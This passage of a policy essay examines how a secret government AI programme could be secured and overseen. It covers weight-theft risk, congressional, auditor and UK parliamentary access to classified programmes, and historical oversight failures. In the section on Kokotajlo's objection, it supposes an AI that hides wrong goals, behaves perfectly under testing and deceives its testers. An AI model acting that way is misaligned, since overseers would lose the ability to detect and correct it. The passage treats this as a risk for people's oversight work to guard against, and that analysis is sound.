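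GAO's *Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2008) traces the omission to an ordinary administrative decision. Military planners had asked for site lists at the normal classification levels, partly because these were easier to share. Their instructions didn't mention special access programmes (SAPs) or compartmented intelligence, so the Defense Intelligence Agency held back a list of more than 80 critical assets.

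Sending the list would not have solved the problem, because key officials in the protection programme were not allowed to read it. Access to SAPs would have been even harder to get, because an official had to "materially and directly contribute" to the particular programme, and protecting its buildings almost certainly didn't count.

The Defense Intelligence Agency inspected secret sites itself, but mainly to prevent the disclosure of information. Its inspectors concentrated on human threats such as terrorism, whereas the department's standard inspections also covered earthquakes, hurricanes, fires and wildlife. A secret site that was well protected against spies might therefore have been vulnerable to flooding. The GAO did not report that any site had failed for this reason.

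The department later fixed the process. According to the GAO, the office in charge of SAPs agreed in April 2009 to make sure its programmes assessed their critical assets by the same standards as everyone else, and the department issued new guidance on handling the information in February 2011. People who already had access did the work, so the department did not have to tell every planner about every secret. But the gap had remained until outside auditors noticed it.

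Aftergood sees this as a stark example of secrecy undermining security (*Some Classified DoD Assets Are Too Secret to Protect*, 2008). Some security officials have similar doubts. M.E. Bowman, a former FBI intelligence official who says he never lost a court case defending secrecy, thinks the old approach of telling as few people as possible has become dysfunctional (FAS's *An Inside View of “Dysfunctional” Information Restrictions*). An AI programme could easily repeat the Pentagon's mistake. For example, if it hid a data centre's purpose from the local power company, engineers might not know to reconnect it first after a storm.

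### Model weights and short ideas

Compartments worked fairly well for the atomic bomb because it was hard to build. Fuchs could describe the design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. A thief with an AI model's weights would need only computers to run it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that the files may be very large, but anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily.

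Dividing the programme into teams does not help if an engineer on one of them can copy the entire model. Reducing the number of people who can copy it is more useful. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model. In an illustrative calculation, cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 20 lowers the annual chance of a leak from 63 per cent to 2 per cent.

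Requiring two people to approve any copying would reduce the risk further. The National Security Agency adopted a similar rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of being disloyal, the chance that both people in a given pair are disloyal is one in a million. Twenty people form 190 possible pairs, so the chance that at least two of them are disloyal is about 0.02 per cent. This assumes that a traitor cannot recruit or threaten a colleague, which a foreign intelligence service would certainly try to do.

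RAND's study describes five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the most capable states. Nevo says a national AI project would need the highest level only if it were important enough to require protection from the best foreign spies. Even then, the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly with the model. This partly answers the complaint that nobody would want to work on such a project. It also resembles Oppenheimer's compromise, with strict controls on a few things and more freedom elsewhere.

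Training methods are harder to protect this way than weights, which a programme can keep from almost everyone with little harm to the work. Researchers told the Harrises that someone could explain an important insight in ten minutes, and an employee could remember an insight like that and take it home without copying a file. Many people need to know such ideas to improve on them, so hiding them from colleagues would slow research in the way Szilard described.

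Restricting staff also does little to stop outside users from extracting information through the model. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it questions. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody had a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting sensitive information, including the weights, from an AI system connected to the internet. A government that gave thousands of officials access to its model would therefore weaken the protection it gained by restricting its engineers.

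### Kokotajlo's objection and the security reply

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would leave too few people to check the most dangerous systems. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for ensuring that a secret AGI is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one could leak information.

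Kokotajlo is most worried about failures that a system tries to hide. If an AI makes an ordinary mistake, its developers can correct it and try again. If an AI has the wrong goals and is capable enough to conceal them, its developers may trust it with more and more responsibility. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of secret development is a system with the wrong goals and a small group of leaders who believe it is safe. Even if the system worked as intended, those leaders would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

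Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make rivals race faster. He now expects them to race almost as fast as they can anyway, and thinks the Chinese government would find out about a secret project even if the American public did not. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress better than from the Soviet Union.

He wants developers to tell the public what their best systems can do and to publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe the systems are safe. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without needing permission. Developers would not publish the weights, but at least 10,000 outside researchers could test the models remotely, under heavy monitoring.

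On the illustrative figures, 30 insiders would have a 45 per cent chance of catching a particular flaw. Outsiders would know less and might each be a hundred times less likely to spot it, but 10,000 of them would still have an 86 per cent chance. This supports Kokotajlo's argument as long as the flaw shows up in the model's answers. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it is tested, all 10,000 might miss the flaw, and a few people who could examine the model's inner workings would be more useful.

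The security objection to having 10,000 testers is that foreign spies could recruit or impersonate any of them. Some testers could collect enough of the model's answers to help train a rival model, and monitoring might not identify them in time. Nevo's warning about connecting a model to the internet applies to testers as much as to ordinary users.

Kokotajlo is probably right that a rival would find out about a large project, since Soviet intelligence heard about plans for an atomic bomb in 1941, before the Manhattan Project began. But knowing that a project exists is much less useful than knowing how to copy it. Fuchs and Hall helped the Soviet Union so much because they described how the bomb worked. A safety case could help a rival if it explained in detail how the developers trained their model, but much less if it described only tests, results and unresolved doubts.

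Kokotajlo and his critics therefore disagree less about publishing the evidence on safety than about letting thousands of outsiders use the model. A programme could partly avoid this disagreement by letting fewer outside experts use the model on its own secure machines. Adding 50 reviewers to the original 30 would raise the chance of catching the flaw from 45 to 80 per cent. Each year there would also be about a 5 per cent chance that one of the newcomers leaked something, but the programme would lose much less if they could not copy the weights.

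## How legislatures, auditors and inspectors reach secret programmes

A secret programme can choose which outside experts to invite to test its model, and can withdraw the invitation. Legislators, auditors and inspectors are harder to refuse, because the law gives some of them a right to know. How useful that right is depends on whether they learn that the programme exists, can see its technical content, have staff who understand it, control the programme's money, and can lawfully warn anyone else.

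### Starting a secret programme in the Pentagon

If officials at the Department of Defense want to protect a new AI model with a special access programme (SAP), the proposal is reviewed inside the department. The office that wants the protection writes a plan, lawyers review it, and a working group from across the department considers it. A more senior panel settles any disagreements. If the information is of a new kind, only the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary may approve the programme, according to the department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024). The department's comptroller leads reviews of the budget, and another of its offices gives independent advice on the cost.

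Under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Department of Defense may not start a special access programme (SAP) until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress, with their defence spending subcommittees. The programme does not need their approval, but they can object during the 30 days and try to cut its funding later.

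Section 119 also calls for annual reports. One gives the department's total budget request for SAPs and, for each programme, a brief description, milestones, past spending and expected cost over the next few years. Another lists new programmes, justifies their secrecy and identifies any existing programme with a similar technology or mission. This comparison would help legislators notice if the Navy and the Air Force were secretly paying for the same model.

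The annual reports may no longer be compulsory. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the duty to send them ended on 31 December 2021, although the wording was still in the section *Special access programs* in August 2026. Congress had chosen that date to end a large group of Pentagon reports. A House committee later praised the decision because some reports cost more than they were worth, according to a passage reproduced on the government contracting website Wifcon. The note does not affect the 30-day notice, so Congress should still be told about each new SAP even if it no longer receives annual reports on existing ones.

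### Who may read about a waived programme

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) says that members of the defence committees may have access to any special access programme (SAP) within their committee's field, whether or not it is publicly acknowledged. Each committee may also have one staff member from each party with access to all of these programmes. Members' personal staff get no access. A member of Congress from outside the defence and intelligence committees needs permission from the Pentagon's SAP office, which first consults the defence committees' leaders.

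For a waived programme, the secretary omits information from the reports after deciding that including it would harm national security. The secretary must decide case by case, and must give the omitted information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. The Federation of American Scientists says eight legislators may learn of such a programme, but Section 119 lists six committees and subcommittees, so up to 12 might qualify.

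Each committee's staff director and one security manager may also have access to waived SAPs. Anyone else needs the approval of the secretary or deputy secretary. A chair worried about an ordinary SAP could send a specialist to question its engineers, but for a waived one would have to rely on the staff director, who also has to run the rest of the committee's business.

Section 119 allows the secretary to waive parts of the reports but does not mention waiving the 30-day notice. Read literally, it requires the department to tell the full committees before it starts a programme, even a waived one. But the department's rules do not give the committees' ordinary members access to waived programmes.

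### How the rules depend on the department

Section 119 applies only to the Department of Defense. If the US government put an AI programme outside the department, different people in Congress would hear about it.

| Where the programme is | Who in Congress hears about it | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | The defence committees | Notice, then a 30-day wait |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories | The defence committees | Notice, then a 30-day wait |
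| The rest of the Department of Energy, or another civilian department | Party leaders, the department's own committees and the two general oversight committees | Notice, then a 30-day wait |
| An intelligence agency | Party leaders and the intelligence and appropriations committees | Notice of the programme and of each compartment |
| Anywhere else, including the White House | The four party leaders | Notice, a 30-day wait, and a briefing before any spending |

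The Harrises would put their project in the Department of Energy, which has two rows in the table. At a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos, the programme would report to the defence committees under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*. In the department's civilian science office, it would report to a wider group. A waiver would also hide less there, because the U.S. Code requires a civilian department to give the withheld information to the same committees, not just their leaders.

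Intelligence agencies call their equivalent of SAPs "controlled access programmes". The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires briefings on each one at least twice a year and an annual list of every active compartment. An agency cannot spend national intelligence funds on a programme or compartment created since December 2024 until it has notified Congress. In principle these are the strongest reporting rules, because legislators can count the compartments and ask why a new one was created.

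The rule for programmes "anywhere in the Federal Government" dates from 2022 and covers those that the president orders personally (U.S. Code). It stops a president from avoiding Congress by running an AI programme from the White House. However, only the party leaders of the two chambers receive information under it, and they are among the busiest people in Washington and were not chosen for their knowledge of machine learning.

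Officials can also restrict information without labelling it a SAP. The Pentagon has used a lighter system called "alternative compensatory control measures", and Congress responded by requiring similar reports on it. Congress has also barred the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defence committees' access to classified programmes that the committees could see when the 2022 defence act became law (U.S. Code).

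### When the programme is a covert action

Separate rules apply to covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad and intends to hide its role. Training a model would not normally count, but secretly using one to sabotage Chinese data centres might. Whether it does depends largely on who carries out the sabotage, because the definition excludes traditional military activities.

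The US president must sign a "finding" that a covert action is necessary, and report the finding in writing to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", who are both parties' leaders in each chamber and on each intelligence committee (U.S. Code). Congress first allowed this in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. A president who gives no advance notice must explain later "in a timely fashion", a phrase that presidents and legislators have interpreted very differently.

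The Gang of Eight is a different group from the eight legislators who might be told about a waived SAP. Officials running a secret AI programme could therefore brief one group on the model and the other on an operation that used it. Neither group would know about both unless they had a member in common or shared what they had learned.

Even full notice does not give Congress a veto, because the U.S. Code does not require the intelligence committees to approve an intelligence activity before it starts. But no agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding, or use intelligence funds for an activity that Congress has refused to fund (U.S. Code). Legislators who oppose an operation can therefore stop its funding, though perhaps only after the operation has taken place.

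### How Congress pays for what it cannot discuss

Congress funds secret programmes through bills that have a public text and a classified annex. The public text might give one large sum for an agency's research, while the annex divides it among named programmes. The appropriations committees set the amounts and can attach conditions. Other members may be able to read parts of the annex in a secure room, but they cannot take it away, show it to an expert or explain to voters why it changed their minds.

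The department shows the budget papers for waived programmes only to the committees' staff directors, so most members voting on the bill will approve the money without knowing what it is for. This can hide a programme that costs a few hundred million dollars. A project on the scale the Harrises expect, at more than $300 billion a year, would be visible in the budget totals, though perhaps not its purpose.

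Congress's strongest power over a secret programme is control of its money, but this power is hard to use precisely. A committee could refuse to fund a model it considered dangerous. It would struggle to write a condition such as "do not deploy this model until it stops deceiving its testers", because somebody would have to judge whether the programme had met the condition.

### Inspectors general and the GAO

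An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. Inspectors can demand records and interview staff, so they can examine the work much more closely than a legislator can. The secretary of defense may stop an investigation to protect national security, but must then give Congress the reasons.

The independence of inspectors general has become less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Departments of Defense and Energy, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector who finds problems in a programme the president favours now has reason to fear dismissal.

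The GAO works for Congress and does not have this problem. It employs scientists and engineers as well as accountants, and could probably assemble a team to examine an AI programme. But the Pentagon gives GAO staff access to SAPs only for specific projects, and its SAP office first consults the leaders of the defence committees unless a law already requires the work. The GAO's rights are weaker in intelligence, where the president can prevent it from suing an agency for records. Someone in Congress therefore has to know enough about a secret programme to ask for an audit before the GAO can start one.

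Legislators can also learn about secret programmes from contractors, and companies would employ most of the researchers in the Harrises' project. Pentagon policy forbids contractors to give SAP material to members of Congress or their staff without the SAP office's approval. But when outsiders sign secrecy agreements for intelligence work, federal law requires the agreements to say that they do not bar disclosures to Congress. An engineer who wanted to tell Congress that a model seemed to be deceiving its testers might need a lawyer to find out which rule applied.

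The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects security at some contractors working on SAPs, but the parts of the Pentagon that run those programmes must find someone else to do this by July 2029. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), which took effect that January, updates the security procedures. Neither change alters what the law requires the department to tell Congress.

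### The committee that watched the atom

Congress once had a much stronger committee for overseeing a secret technology. In 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to supervise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme from General Groves. The committee had nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party.

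The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant volunteering information so that members did not have to guess what to ask about. The committee had its own cleared staff and could hire experts. Members often stayed for many years and came to know the subject well. Congress later used the same words for the president's duty to inform the intelligence committees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains.

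The US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, whereas most joint committees can only study a subject and report on it. From 1954 it also gained growing control over the Atomic Energy Commission's spending. By the mid-1960s the commission needed the committee's authorisation for its whole budget before the appropriations committees provided the money. Officials therefore had reason to answer the committee's questions, because they needed the same members to approve projects such as reactors.

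Many members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported the nuclear programmes they oversaw. The committee pressed for the hydrogen bomb, supported nuclear submarines and promoted civilian nuclear power. In 1957 it backed a law that limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. Critics said it had become the industry's advocate, and its near-monopoly on nuclear matters made it hard for sceptics on other committees to get involved.

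In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted and regulated reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission, had a similar conflict of interest, and in 1977 Congress abolished it and divided its work among other committees. A committee overseeing a secret AI programme could easily become loyal to the programme in the same way. Its members would have spent years defending a very expensive project to colleagues who were not allowed to know what it did, and an embarrassing safety report would reflect badly on them as well as on the programme.

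### How Britain would pay for a secret AI unit

Britain has no equivalent of the 30-day notice. Ministers can start a secret programme without telling any parliamentary committee beforehand, and Parliament approves a department's budget in large sums that need not reveal the programme.

The main obstacle is the department's accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who must answer personally to Parliament for whether spending is lawful, proper, practical and good value. If a minister insists on spending that fails these tests, the accounting officer asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The auditor normally receives a copy, though the government can keep a direction from the public while secrecy is necessary. Departments also need the Treasury's consent for unusual or contentious spending, which would presumably include a secret frontier model.

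The National Audit Office audits departments' accounts and examines afterwards whether they got value for money. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons and does not work for ministers, as the office's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) explains. The office has a legal right to see the documents it needs, but it may not question the merits of a policy. It could report that an AI unit had paid too much for chips, but not that the model should never have been built.

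The office's reports go to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question accounting officers, usually in public. The committee has no routine access to secrets, so it relies on departments to brief its chair in confidence. In August 2025 a Treasury official told the committee that ministers decide what confidential information to share with it. A department does not have to notify Parliament outside the normal reporting cycle just because it has new spending, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2025). Departments must report serious losses and give the auditor whatever the auditor needs to form an opinion on the accounts.

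Such duties depend on the department admitting that it has something to report. The government news site WiredGov reports that the Ministry of Defence had recently not told either the committee or the auditor about a data loss and a secret resettlement scheme that the ministry expected to cost about £850 million.

### The gap outside the intelligence agencies

The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine MPs and peers, has routine access to secrets. Parliament strengthened its powers in 2013. The committee oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force and three bodies that work on intelligence assessment, national security policy and homeland security (Intelligence and Security Committee).

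The committee can demand information about anything these bodies do except their current operations, for which it needs ministers' agreement (Intelligence and Security Committee). Ministers can still refuse to hand over some sensitive material. The Institute for Government points out that the committee works in private and depends on the government for its information.

A secret AI unit in GCHQ would clearly fall within the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit. A unit in the Ministry of Defence outside Defence Intelligence would not, nor would one built around the AI Security Institute, now in the Cabinet Office. The National Audit Office could examine either unit's spending, and the Public Accounts Committee could question its accounting officer, but no parliamentary committee would have both authority over the unit and routine access to secrets. The prime minister could fix this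 by agreeing with the Intelligence and Security Committee to add the unit to the memorandum that lists what the committee oversees.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has already had difficulty with its existing work. In May 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, publicly asked for more money and complained of "continued interference" by the Cabinet Office (Dunton, 2025, *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office*). The committee traced the problem to the Cabinet Office's control over its staff and resources (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). An AI unit in the Cabinet Office would make this conflict worse, because the department would be funding the people who inspected its own model.

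The Intelligence and Security Committee met the prime minister in July 2025 for the first time in more than ten years, and he promised to explore all options for making the committee independent. The committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) calls this "a very positive reset", but also says that earlier problems had at times left the committee unable to do its statutory job.

By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had agreed to increase the Intelligence and Security Committee's resources, according to a ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). An MP had also asked for the committee to have powers to summon witnesses and punish intelligence officials who mislead it. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2013 Act was designed to give the committee the access it needs (Parallel Parliament).

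### The overseers compared

The table applies the five tests to a secret AI programme. It shows what each body's powers allow, which may be more than its members achieve in practice.

| Overseer | Learns that it exists? | Sees technical content? | Has expert staff? | Controls money? | Can warn others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence committees, ordinary SAP | Yes, before it starts | Yes, if they ask | A few cleared staff | Yes | Only people with access |
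| Leaders of those committees, waived SAP | Yes | Mostly through briefings | Staff directors only | Yes, through the committee's bill | Barely, even within the committee |
| Inspector general | Usually | Yes, unless the secretary intervenes | Investigators, with few AI specialists | No | Yes, Congress |
| GAO | Only if someone asks it to look | Yes, for an approved project | Yes | No | Yes, Congress |
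| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it guarded its secrets closely |
| UK National Audit Office | If the department tells it or the accounts reveal it | Yes, where relevant to spending | Mostly financial | No | Yes, Parliament |
| UK Public Accounts Committee | Only if someone tells it | Not routinely | Relies on the auditor | No | Yes, in public |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes, in the bodies it oversees | Yes, with exceptions | A small staff | No | Yes, after the government removes secrets |

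Congress has a clear advantage over Parliament in money and advance notice, but the legislators with access to secret programmes have few experts. The GAO, which does have experts, has no standing access. A committee could order the GAO to audit an AI programme if its leaders were willing to share the secret.

The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could reveal a dangerous programme on the Senate floor. But colleagues could punish the senator, and the government might refuse to share secrets in future. The Senate intelligence committee can instead ask the full Senate to release classified information over the president's objection. The defence committees' leaders have no comparable procedure for a waived special access programme (SAP).

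The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did best on these tests, which measure whether overseers could find a problem and act on it, but not whether they would want to. The committee's critics still thought it asked too few hard questions. Legislators who choose to join a committee on a technology often already believe in it.

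## What overseers of secret programmes found and missed

Legal powers help only if overseers use them in time. The six secret programmes examined here, five American and one British, range from the atomic bomb to a nuclear rocket that never flew. Their overseers caught some serious problems, but usually late, and in two cases only because somebody new gained access.

### Two billion dollars for an unnamed project

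The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The War Department put the spending under broad headings in the army's budget, such as one for speeding up production.

Senator Harry Truman came close to discovering the Manhattan Project. In June 1943 his committee, which looked for waste in the war effort, began asking about a huge plant near Pasco, Washington, where the project planned to make plutonium. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned Truman and asked him to drop the inquiry, and Truman agreed at once. When the committee tried again in 1944, Stimson refused to let it in and complained in his diary that Truman was a nuisance.

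That summer the committee had reported that a Curtiss-Wright factory in Ohio was supplying the army with defective aircraft engines that inspectors had approved. Nobody knows whether it would have found anything as serious at the plutonium plant with the same access.

Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House on the atomic bomb project in February 1944 and four senators that June. The seven agreed to get the project's funding approved without explaining it to other members. In 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to challenge the spending in public, and the army let him and four colleagues tour Oak Ridge that May. Truman did not get a full account until 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

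The seven leaders could consent to the project but had no way to check it. A report to President Roosevelt in December 1942 had itemised costs of about $500 million, a quarter of the eventual total. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the civilian side of the war economy, warned Roosevelt that the project might fail and suggested that impartial scientists review it, but Stimson saw no need for a review.

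Overseers also missed the question of whether the United States should still finish its bomb. The project had begun as a race against Germany, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. No congressional committee was in a position to raise the question. That changed only after the war, when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gained a right to the kind of information Stimson had refused Truman.

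### Chevaline and the missing billion

Britain's nuclear submarines carried American Polaris missiles, and in the early 1970s ministers feared that new Soviet defences around Moscow would stop the warheads. They approved an upgrade, later called Chevaline, that would hide the warheads among decoys. In 1972 officials expected it to cost £175 million. By 1980 the figure was about £1 billion, though high inflation accounts for a large part of the increase.

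Governments of both parties kept the project from Parliament, and most cabinet ministers knew little about it. They funded it under general headings in the defence budget, so MPs approved the money every year without knowing what it was for. No overseer uncovered the project. Francis Pym, the defence secretary in a new Conservative government, announced it to the Commons in January 1980. This embarrassed the Labour opposition, many of whose MPs had not known that the previous Labour government was paying for it.

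The Public Accounts Committee investigated, and in 1982 it criticised the Ministry of Defence for not telling Parliament about such a large project or its rising cost. The committee could explain the overrun, but it was too late to do anything about it because the ministry had already spent most of the money and the navy was about to put the new system to sea.

Its report led the ministry to start sending the committee regular figures on its largest projects, and the auditor's annual Major Projects Reports grew out of this. The government had already been more open about the cost of Chevaline's successor, Trident. When it announced in July 1980 that it would buy the missiles, it published an estimate of up to £5 billion, which it then updated for years. Trident's warheads were as secret as Chevaline's, so the government could have published Chevaline's cost and still kept its design secret.

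### The bomber whose auditors could not get in

The A-12 was meant to be a stealth bomber for the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and the Pentagon made it a special access programme (SAP) from the start. In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop it and build eight test aircraft for at most $4.8 billion, and to pay any costs above that themselves.

A small Pentagon office normally checked contracts as large as the A-12's by comparing the work done with the money spent. Its analysts often spotted trouble before the armed services reported it. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) explains that the A-12's classification kept the office from doing this routine check. Abba worked in the office and first wrote his account in 1991.

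Because the Cold War was ending, Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, ordered a review of four expensive aircraft, and one of his officials arranged access for the office to the A-12's figures on 26 March 1990. An analyst called the contract a disaster the same day. Within two days the office estimated that the contract would exceed its ceiling by $1 billion and run at least a year late.

John Betti, the official in charge of buying weapons, heard the estimate on 4 April. He asked the contractors, who told him there would be little or no excess. Betti believed them, partly because he regarded Gary Christle, the head of the office, as "a new kid on the block" with A-12 data. Restricted access therefore did harm both by keeping the office out for two years and by giving Betti a reason to discount what it then found.

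On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the aircraft was on course. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more for $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors admitted that the overrun would be more than they could absorb.

The Navy's inquiry, which reported that November, concluded that existing controls would have revealed the problems if people had operated them properly, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The inquiry did not put most of the blame on secrecy. The contractors' own accounting systems worked well. Abba, who discussed the inquiry with Christle, one of its members, adds that one admiral suppressed the bad figures so they would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage.

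People with access had also warned of overruns. In 1989 a Navy analyst predicted an overrun of up to $200 million, but the programme manager gave his superiors a lower figure. That autumn the Pentagon comptroller's staff warned that the A-12 was $500 million over its ceiling and two years late. One of them said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) that the Pentagon shelved their warning because "no one agreed with us". Someone in Christle's office would probably have agreed if the office had seen the same data.

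The magazine lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, along with protective naval officers, timid officials and optimistic contractors. Cheney's staff could not examine the programme, and people passed on orally information they would normally have written down. Warnings were therefore more likely to be lost, and it was harder to establish afterwards who had received them.

Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. By then the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion, and the first flight had slipped by more than two years (GAO (1991)). Betti resigned and the Navy punished three officers. The inquiry told the Pentagon to create a pool of experts for special reviews and to "resolve any shortfalls in oversight due to security requirements". The contractors fought the cancellation in court until 2014. They claimed that the government had withheld its knowledge of stealth technology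 from them. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide this without exposing state secrets, so the courts could not settle who was at fault for the failure.

### A nuclear rocket and the reasons for hiding it

In 1987 the organisation running President Reagan's missile defence research began work on a rocket, powered by a nuclear reactor, that would intercept Soviet missiles. The programme, called Timber Wind, had a budget of about $139 million over five years. Only 100 people knew that the organisation had started it, including 12 from the Department of Energy, which had most of the government's expertise in reactors.

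The Pentagon must notify Congress of new special access programmes (SAPs) because Congress was concerned about the growth of the "black budget", according to the Congressional Research Service (1989).

Timber Wind became public in 1991, after someone with access gave information to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists. That September he wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general, alleging that officials had used secrecy to avoid controversy, had not kept Congress properly informed, and planned to test a reactor in the atmosphere.

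*The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992), a report by the Department of Defense Inspector General, examined whether the rocket programme had needed special access status. Pentagon rules required a written explanation of why ordinary secrecy would not be enough. The auditors accepted none of the three reasons the missile defence organisation had given.

The programme's managers wanted to hide the link between this type of reactor and missile defence, but unclassified studies had already discussed it. They feared the Soviet Union would copy the idea or prepare against it, but the US government had worked openly on nuclear rockets in the 1960s. They also wanted to protect a technological lead. They expected to have an engine in three to five years, while experts in the field thought the technology would take 17 years.

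The government already had strict rules for nuclear secrets, but the auditors found no record that anyone had considered using those instead. Pentagon managers said that officials had examined the request closely, but could produce no documents to prove it. One official also justified the secrecy by saying that the Soviet Union might think the rocket broke a treaty limiting missile defences. The auditors said this was not a valid reason for secrecy.

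The auditors found less support for Aftergood's other allegations. Three congressional staff members had access to the programme, and several committees had held hearings. The tests had followed the Department of Energy's safety procedures. The auditors thought the programme was over-classified but did not find that officials had originally classified it to avoid embarrassment. After the Air Force took over the work in October 1991, however, officials kept hiding its connection with Timber Wind to avoid embarrassment over the leak, although a presidential order forbids using classification for that purpose.

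The managers disputed the main finding and were right about at least one thing. The auditors had suggested in a draft that the programme might have broken the law on atomic energy, but they withdrew the suggestion after reading the managers' comments. The Air Force agreed that the report contained no secrets, so the public could read both sides.

In 1988 Congress ordered a review by the Defense Science Board, a panel of expert advisers. In January 1991 the board recommended ending special access so that people could openly debate the rocket's safety. Insiders had therefore begun to win the argument against secrecy before the leak, which mainly let the public see that argument.

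### A headquarters in plain view

The National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates American spy satellites, and the government did not admit that it existed until September 1992. In 1994 the agency was building a headquarters near Washington, in view of passing drivers. That August the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained publicly that it was spending more than $300 million on the building without having properly told them.

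Officials replied that they had given Congress the information over several years, and some members of the House committee agreed. A joint review by the CIA and the Pentagon found no intention to mislead but criticised the office for not following normal budget practice. The office had spread the cost across its budget requests, so a legislator would have had to know about the building already to add up the figures.

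The dispute led overseers to examine the rest of the office's finances more closely. In 1995 it emerged that its satellite programmes had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent funds, and later reviews put the total at about $4 billion. The programmes had asked for money well before they needed it and kept what was left over. Internal secrecy made the total hard to see, because each programme kept separate accounts. Even the CIA director and the defense secretary, who were jointly responsible for the office, had not known the total.

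In February 1996 they removed the office's director and deputy director. The office brought in stronger financial managers, and Congress spent some of the surplus elsewhere. The Senate committee had controlled the office's budget authorisation all along but still missed billions of dollars because nobody had added up the accounts.

### One lawyer for a surveillance programme

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President Bush let the National Security Agency intercept some communications into and out of the United States without a court order. He also authorised other activities, which later turned out to include collecting telephone and internet records in bulk. The programme is best known by its code name, Stellar Wind. Bush renewed it about every 45 days and personally decided which lawyers and other non-operational staff could know about it.

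Congress later ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to investigate. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) shows how few lawyers could check whether the programme was legal. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the government on difficult legal questions, and its lawyers normally review one another's opinions. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only one of them with access to Stellar Wind, and his supervisor did not have access. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, approved the programme as legal on the day he first heard about it, and the White House refused to let him consult his deputy or chief of staff.

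Yoo wrote that a 1978 law requiring court orders for this kind of surveillance did not restrict the president in wartime. He did not mention that the law allows surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out the leading Supreme Court case on presidential power in war, and described some of the programme's activities inaccurately.

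When Yoo left, the White House gave access to another lawyer, Patrick Philbin, who persuaded it to admit Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office. They soon doubted Yoo's analysis, and by August 2003 Philbin was raising these doubts with Ashcroft. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to renew its approval of the programme. White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to ask for his signature, but he refused. The president renewed the programme anyway. Several officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign, and within a week the president had agreed to change some activities and stop others.

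The inspectors general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to have relied on a single lawyer. A colleague who knew the 1978 law well could have quickly spotted the provision the lawyer omitted. Instead, the mistake went uncorrected for almost two years, while the president kept renewing the programme based on the flawed analysis.

The restrictions caused other problems. No Justice Department lawyer who handled terrorism prosecutions had access until mid-2004, so the people best qualified to judge whether defendants were entitled to see evidence from the programme could not do so. CIA analysts often did not know which reports came from the programme. Partly for this reason, the CIA's inspector general could not determine how effective it had been.

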